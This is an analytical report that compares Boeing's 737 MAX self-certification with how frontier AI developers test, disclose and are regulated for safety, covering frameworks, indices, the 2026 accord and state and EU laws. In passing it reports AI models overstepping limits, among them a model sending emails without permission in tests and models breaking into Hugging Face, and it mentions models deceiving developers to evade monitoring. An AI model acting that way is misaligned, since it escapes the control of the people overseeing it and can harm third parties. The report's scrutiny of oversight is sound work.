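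The committee later published internal messages showing what some staff thought of simulator training. In March 2017, the 737's chief technical pilot wrote, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." That December, he told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of such training. The messages are strong evidence of motive but weaker evidence that he knew MCAS was dangerous.

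Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that the workforce was exhausted, that 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established procedures. He said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" and recommended temporarily stopping the production line.

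Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell that the military would stop operations in such conditions, and Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson took early retirement in August. The factory appears to have built both aircraft that crashed shortly after his warnings. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its lawyers, offering to share what he knew with the investigation.

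Pierson had no part in the design and didn't know about its flaws. The committee didn't show that factory defects caused either crash, and the faulty sensor in the first crash was a refurbished part that an airline mechanic had installed the day before. His case is better evidence of how Boeing's management treated a warning than of why the aircraft crashed.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a false reading from that sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser controls, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warning messages but did not record that the crew had cut the power.

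The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as they tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Boeing had designed a system that depended on pilots reacting correctly to software most of them had never heard of. Some commentators blamed the pilots and the airlines' maintenance. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, but its captain had flown more than 5,100 hours on 737s.

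The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. In a December 2018 risk assessment, it estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

### What Congress and the courts did

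The House committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight had both failed. It also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which keeps delegation but requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move an airliner's flight controls without a pilot's command, and about how that system can fail. The law also requires the FAA to approve newly selected representatives and bars company supervisors from interfering with their work.

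In January 2021 the Justice Department criminally charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed an agreement to defer prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper anti-fraud programme. But a year later it agreed not to prosecute, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

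Under the new deal, Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 31 March 2026, the appeals court refused to revive the case, ruling that it lacked jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In April, the victims' families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

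The families have had more success in the civil courts. In August 2026, more than seven years after the Ethiopian crash, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in it, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court, Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated*.

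### The defence of self-assessment

There is a good case for letting manufacturers assess their own products, because the engineers who designed a new aircraft know it best. A regulator repeating their work would need thousands of specialists, and would probably have to hire them from the manufacturers. Aviation authorities around the world delegate some certification work for these reasons, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Flying became very safe over that half-century. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year.

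The argument from expertise is convincing about who should run the tests, but it doesn't show that company managers should control which results the regulator hears about. The argument from staffing is weaker than it looks, because an agency too small to do the work may also be too small to check it. In 2017, unions representing FAA engineers warned that auditing designs after certification was unlikely to catch unsafe features. They also thought it went against human nature to assume that a company with large financial incentives would always judge its own compliance correctly.

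The safety record is harder to dismiss, because those nine good years came after the FAA had given Boeing more control, but most of the aircraft flying then had probably been certified under the older arrangements. The committee names two Boeing models developed under the newer programme, the 787 Dreamliner and the 737 MAX, and regulators grounded both. Two models are too few to prove that the programme was at fault, and the committee doesn't blame it for all their problems.

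Delegation had worked for a long time, so something about it presumably changed. The FAA still set the standard, although it exempted the MAX from needing a modern crew-alerting system after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. Boeing's employees still ran most of the tests, as they always had, and the FAA still signed the certificate and could ground the fleet. The largest change was in who saw the failures. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. The change also weakened the FAA's role as the decision-maker, because the agency was approving a system it didn't fully understand.

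Boeing had plenty to lose from a crash, but that didn't make it more careful, partly because the losses would fall on the company as a whole, while individuals answered for schedules and budgets. After the MAX's first flight, Boeing rewarded Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the MCAS redesign, with stock options for keeping to schedule. Liability also can't deter decision-makers from risks they haven't been told about, and Teal said he hadn't known that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react.

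### The six questions for a frontier model

Typical arrangements for releasing a frontier model in the United States compare with those for the MAX as follows.

| Question | Boeing 737 MAX | Typical frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The FAA, with some exceptions for Boeing | Mostly the developer, in its safety framework |
| Who runs the tests? | Mostly Boeing | The developer, sometimes with testers it invites |
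| Who sees the failures? | Boeing, and the FAA when Boeing told it | The developer, which publishes a summary |
| Who decides? | The FAA, relying on Boeing's findings | The developer's management |
| Who bears the cost of error? | Passengers and crews, then Boeing and the airlines | Users and third parties, then the developer if it loses customers or lawsuits |
| Who can reverse it? | The FAA and foreign regulators | The developer if it hosts the model, or a court in some cases |

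The two cases are most alike in relying on the maker's expertise. An AI developer's staff know how they trained a model and which tests it nearly failed, much as Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS behaved. In both cases, outsiders depend on what those people tell them.

Boeing and AI developers also face similar commercial pressure. The MAX's managers were trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model and kept a countdown clock in their conference room. AI developers compete to release first, and when a safety test delays a launch, the developer knows what it will lose and when, while the accident the test might prevent may never happen.

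Boeing redesigned MCAS after assessing it and didn't redo the assessment. This also has a close parallel in AI, because developers change their models, and the software around them, far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They also warn against judging a whole system by examining one part in isolation, which is roughly what happened when different FAA offices knew different things about MCAS.

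In *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, Forum AI uses the 737 MAX to argue for independent private certifiers of AI models. Forum AI evaluates models, so it would benefit from such a system. The MAX case also supports the argument less directly than Forum AI suggests. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, and the FAA was legally independent of Boeing, yet neither safeguard revealed the ten-second result. An independent certifier that saw only what a developer chose to show it could fail in the same way.

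The comparison is limited because aviation had more oversight in place than AI does. An airliner needs a government certificate before it can carry passengers, while an American AI developer can release a model without any comparable approval. Aviation also had agreed standards. The four-second guideline poorly predicted how pilots would react to MCAS, but it was public, so investigators could later compare Boeing's test result with it. When an AI developer sets its own thresholds, outsiders may have no accepted figure to judge it against.

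An AI developer that hosts its own model has one advantage over Boeing. It can withdraw the model within minutes and return customers to an older version, whereas the MAX was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. This helps only if the developer notices the problem and wants to act, and it doesn't help once other people have downloaded the model.

Under an international convention, a country where an airliner crashes must also open an inquiry, and the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities both published reports on the MAX. Congress also obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. Crashes are hard to miss, but an AI model's part in a fraud or a cyberattack may never be discovered. If an AI developer had a test result comparable to Boeing's ten-second one, outsiders would be much less likely to find it.

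## What published safety frameworks and system cards disclose

Developers report their safety tests mainly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a limit. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An outsider can compare the two documents to see whether a company reports having done what it promised, but can't tell from them whether the report is complete.

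### How a framework is meant to work

A safety framework turns steps like OpenAI's, from test to safeguard to decision, into conditional promises. For example, the developer sets a threshold in advance for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and promises to have certain safeguards working before it continues with any model that crosses the threshold. Setting the threshold early matters because the company commits itself before it has a finished model to sell.

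Anthropic also hoped that under this arrangement staff would build safeguards faster because a launch depended on them, rivals would copy the policy, and a model that crossed a threshold would give governments a clear reason to act. In February 2026 the company judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had developed filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The third hope mostly failed, because the tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

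### Biological weapons, from policy to system card

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers significant help to people with fairly modest resources and skills who want to make a known kind of weapon. The higher one covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises certain protections regardless of what its competitors do. These include classifiers (programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), limits on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model.

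In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a digest of the system card, the model could give specific advice that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic listed its safeguards, including improved classifiers and a bounty programme for people who find ways past them. It described the remaining catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible".

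A reader can confirm that these are the safeguards the policy calls for, and anyone with an account can try to defeat the classifiers on Anthropic's public models. The judgement about the threshold is harder to check because it depends on what counts as significant help. Anthropic concedes that its evidence is unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that an amateur could build a weapon. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models exist.

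The list of safeguards did not reveal a large exception, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), released that August. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers didn't run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody could spot the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts.

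Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous answers. The actual harm may therefore have been small. But Anthropic had assessed this risk in February without knowing about the gap. It has since raised its rating, but only to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The February assessment seems to have been sincere, but a careful reader who compared it with the policy would still have been misled.

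Other omissions are more routine. Brundage and colleagues complain of missing test conditions and unreported bad results. A model that fails a safety test 70% of the time has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in five runs, so a reported pass means little unless the reader knows how many runs there were. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

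Companies also seldom publish their employees' disagreements. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The experiment is interesting, but Claude is also the kind of system being assessed, and readers would probably learn more from a summary of staff objections. Anthropic does share unredacted Risk Reports with its regular staff, according to Williams and Freund, so at least some employees can notice a false statement.

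### Five developers compared

The table draws mostly on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The last column is the average grade its reviewers gave each company's framework.

| Developer | Danger thresholds | Who decides | Outside checks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed but mostly qualitative | In some cases the board and a separate trust must approve the Risk Report | Yearly review of procedures; review of Risk Reports in narrow cases | B- |
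| OpenAI | Risk tiers, few of them measurable | Management, which can override the Safety Advisory Group | Several outside testers, some of them paid by OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Few of them measurable | Unclear which body could stop a release without the executives | Some paid outside testing, no formal audit | C |
| Meta | Undisclosed | The board has no specified power over releases | No audit mechanism | C- |
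| xAI | At least one numerical limit | No defined authority | No audit or oversight body | D |

Four other companies in the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, have no published framework at all.

Even companies with safety frameworks don't always follow the plain meaning of the text. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. Deep in the safety report, the company acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods.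 It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied. It later said that it had run additional tests and that they confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the launch, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people had been using a new model for seven days before its card was published.

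xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that a loss of control is arguably more likely when a model acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

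xAI has the weakest framework of the five by the reviewers' grades, but its breach is the easiest to demonstrate, because the company had published a number. Outsiders can't catch Meta in the same way while its thresholds remain undisclosed. A numerical limit is also easier to game, however. A result of 49% would look more reassuring if an outside tester had obtained it on questions that xAI hadn't seen.

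### What the scores measure

For the summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

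Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored just under 0.9, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Every company got its lowest or joint-lowest grade for its plans to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the highest grade in that category was a D+.

The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their exact grades. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. A few indicators also have little to do with safe deployment. One credits companies for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Someone who disagrees with that call would see no reason to lower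 a company's grade for refusing to sign it.

The more serious limit is that the institute, by its own account, can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the reviewers who ranked Anthropic first didn't know that its classifiers had been off for contractors for 11 months. They also didn't know about the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, at least one of which had already happened. The index can show that xAI publishes less than Anthropic about how it manages risk, but not how many undisclosed failures either company has had.

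The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose about building their models, the models' properties and their use. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had added new indicators and companies since the previous edition, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. The index also doesn't rate safety, so a company could score well by disclosing nearly everything about a model with poor safeguards.

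Another study scored companies on voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the commitments in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. They promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

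*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

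The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. A company with excellent security would also get a zero if it published nothing about that security, and it might have good reason to keep the details from thieves. But the companies had made a public promise, and two years later the public mostly had no way to tell whether they had kept it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

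Anthropic's original safety policy included a clause, quoted by PC Gamer, that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's safety work fell behind. Many people took this as a firm commitment. Anthropic removed the clause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model used to be a commitment at higher danger levels, but is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

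Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others carried on, it would fall behind and less careful companies might take the lead. It adds that it couldn't meet some of the higher standards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". It had also hoped that governments would act as the danger grew, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

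The old policy also gave the company a motive to misjudge its own tests. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy if the company itself decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

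The change to the threshold for AI research shows why outsiders might worry. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, meaning that the model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover much of the same ground, so it may have gained little from the change, but the timing is awkward. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review, objected that Anthropic's argument about this risk overlooked how much AI could speed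 up research before automating it fully.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons from whether a model could significantly help expert teams to whether it can substitute for scarce human expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new test leaves out other ways a model could help. In August the company stopped short of saying that its models had crossed the new threshold, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. Outsiders can't tell whether the models would have stayed below the old threshold, but they do know that it changed, because Anthropic publishes every version of the policy with the changes marked.

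In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some unreleased models and explains why the company decided to proceed. It also keeps a public list of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined, with a deadline of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record the goal as complete on 6 October. Outsiders can check the dates, but Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result.

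Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company is giving up on hard barriers to release and will rely instead on arguments it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund's first reaction was also negative. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They also noticed that the policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight of the company, the power to request a review in other cases.

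Williams and Freund eventually accepted the change. The old policy had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic would probably never have paused. If they were right, the company had to choose between admitting this and keeping a promise it would probably break or argue its way around.

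This is a good defence of the revision but reflects badly on the original promise. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, people who trusted it more because of the commitment were mistaken for more than two years, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. Similar promises by other developers deserve the same doubt. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's framework now allows requirements to be adjusted in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has weakened its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

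### The September 2026 accord

A joint promise might last longer than separate ones if companies abandon promises because their rivals haven't made them. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Donald Trump at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to examine the auditor's findings. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment and stop models from hacking into other systems.

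The companies that signed the agreement face no stated penalty for breaking it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another's lapses, but they can't see inside each other's companies, and they share an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

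Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. But his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. The signatories were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by asking for an auditor and a board committee, which would give people other than a company's managers a regular view of its failures. It also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But the main steps concern who checks a company's controls and don't define a level of danger at which a company must stop, so they don't replace the promise that Anthropic gave up in February.

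The public can read the accord because Trump posted it online. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in August the White House had prepared a separate voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models before release and planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept an agreement if they don't know its terms.

### Public relations or a promise to hold companies to

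One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused developers of "safety-washing", meaning selling products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Publishing a long report is weak evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company would publish one too.

Some of the contents are harder to explain as publicity. One example is the admission that a company's bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months. Another is Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that, in tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had given help towards chemical weapons and sent emails without permission, which became an NDTV news story. Admissions like these make the rest of a report somewhat more credible, but they don't show that it is complete, since a company might admit to one problem and hide a worse one.

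A written promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to, which is a better reply to the sceptics. In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok, critics relied on a framework they could compare the release with. Without one, they would have had only their own opinion of what was safe, which the companies could have ignored more easily. OpenAI, Google and xAI all had to give reasons, and readers can now judge those reasons.

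This only works well for precise promises, and companies that make them take a risk. xAI drew criticism because it had published a number, and Anthropic because it had said it would pause. A developer that promises only to "consider" appropriate measures can hardly break its word. The risk grows when a promise becomes enforceable. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher points out that Anthropic didn't submit its Responsible Scaling Policy for this purpose. It wrote a separate, much thinner document that defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with that document, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

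## Laws that make published safety promises binding

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Their laws have roughly the same requirements: a developer must write down how it will manage the most serious risks, follow that plan, report serious incidents to an authority and avoid misleading people about any of this. The developer still chooses most of the plan's content. If it promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons and then skips the test, it breaks the law, but the law doesn't set how hard the test should be or which result should stop a release.

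*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), warns that rules written too early may lock in poor methods, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Laws like California's therefore leave the methods to the companies, which have much of the expertise, and aim to produce evidence that later laws can use.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
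|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same revenue test | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of the framework and model report |
| What the authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; a disclosure statement | Full framework and model reports; incident reports; technical documents on request |
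| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

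The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the most extensive duties on large developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers can be fined under the law for breaking its transparency rules.

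A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

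The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

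Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report the break-in under SB 53 probably depended on that last category. On a fair reading of the law, a developer could lose control of a model several times without having to report an incident to the state.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the online portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They can't read anyone else's reports, because the law exempts these from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office will instead produce a yearly summary without company names.

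### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

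The amended law closely follows California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that lawmakers replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test for large developers, and cut the penalties. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, gives the new maximums as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York is stricter than California in two ways that may matter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. They will also deal with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless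 it has filed a current disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the fees. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

This is still much weaker than a licence that depends on a model being safe. But the office decides what information the statement must contain, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking power broad, so New York could demand more detail without passing another law. The Act has no enforcement record yet because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

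### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold or offered in the European Union, wherever the developer is based. All providers have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They also have to keep technical documents and give information to companies that build on the model, though some providers that release their models openly are exempt from these two duties. Providers of models that pose systemic risk also have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

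The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its chapter on safety and security asks a developer to write a framework and to send the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, a report on each model, generally by the time of release. It sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. A developer may therefore have to report a cyberattack in Europe even if it injures nobody. The public sees less than in California, since signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

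Complying with the Act is mandatory whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply, while others have to show this some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Gallagher put Anthropic's yearly revenue rate at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. A fine of 3% of that amount would be nearly $600 million, or almost 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026, so its enforcement record is at most four months old.

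### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of ignoring its own framework and argued that this broke the law. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

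Both sides agreed on most of the facts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* shows that the company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it reached that level. This caution was to OpenAI's credit, but it also appeared to trigger the framework's safeguards against misalignment. Midas said OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

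If the attorney general had sued, the case would have depended on which reading the court accepted. If high cyber ability alone triggers the requirement, the court would have had to decide only whether the safeguards existed. If the requirement also depends on autonomy, the court would have had to decide how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI held nearly all the evidence on that. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it would be hard to prove the model's autonomy without access to the tests.

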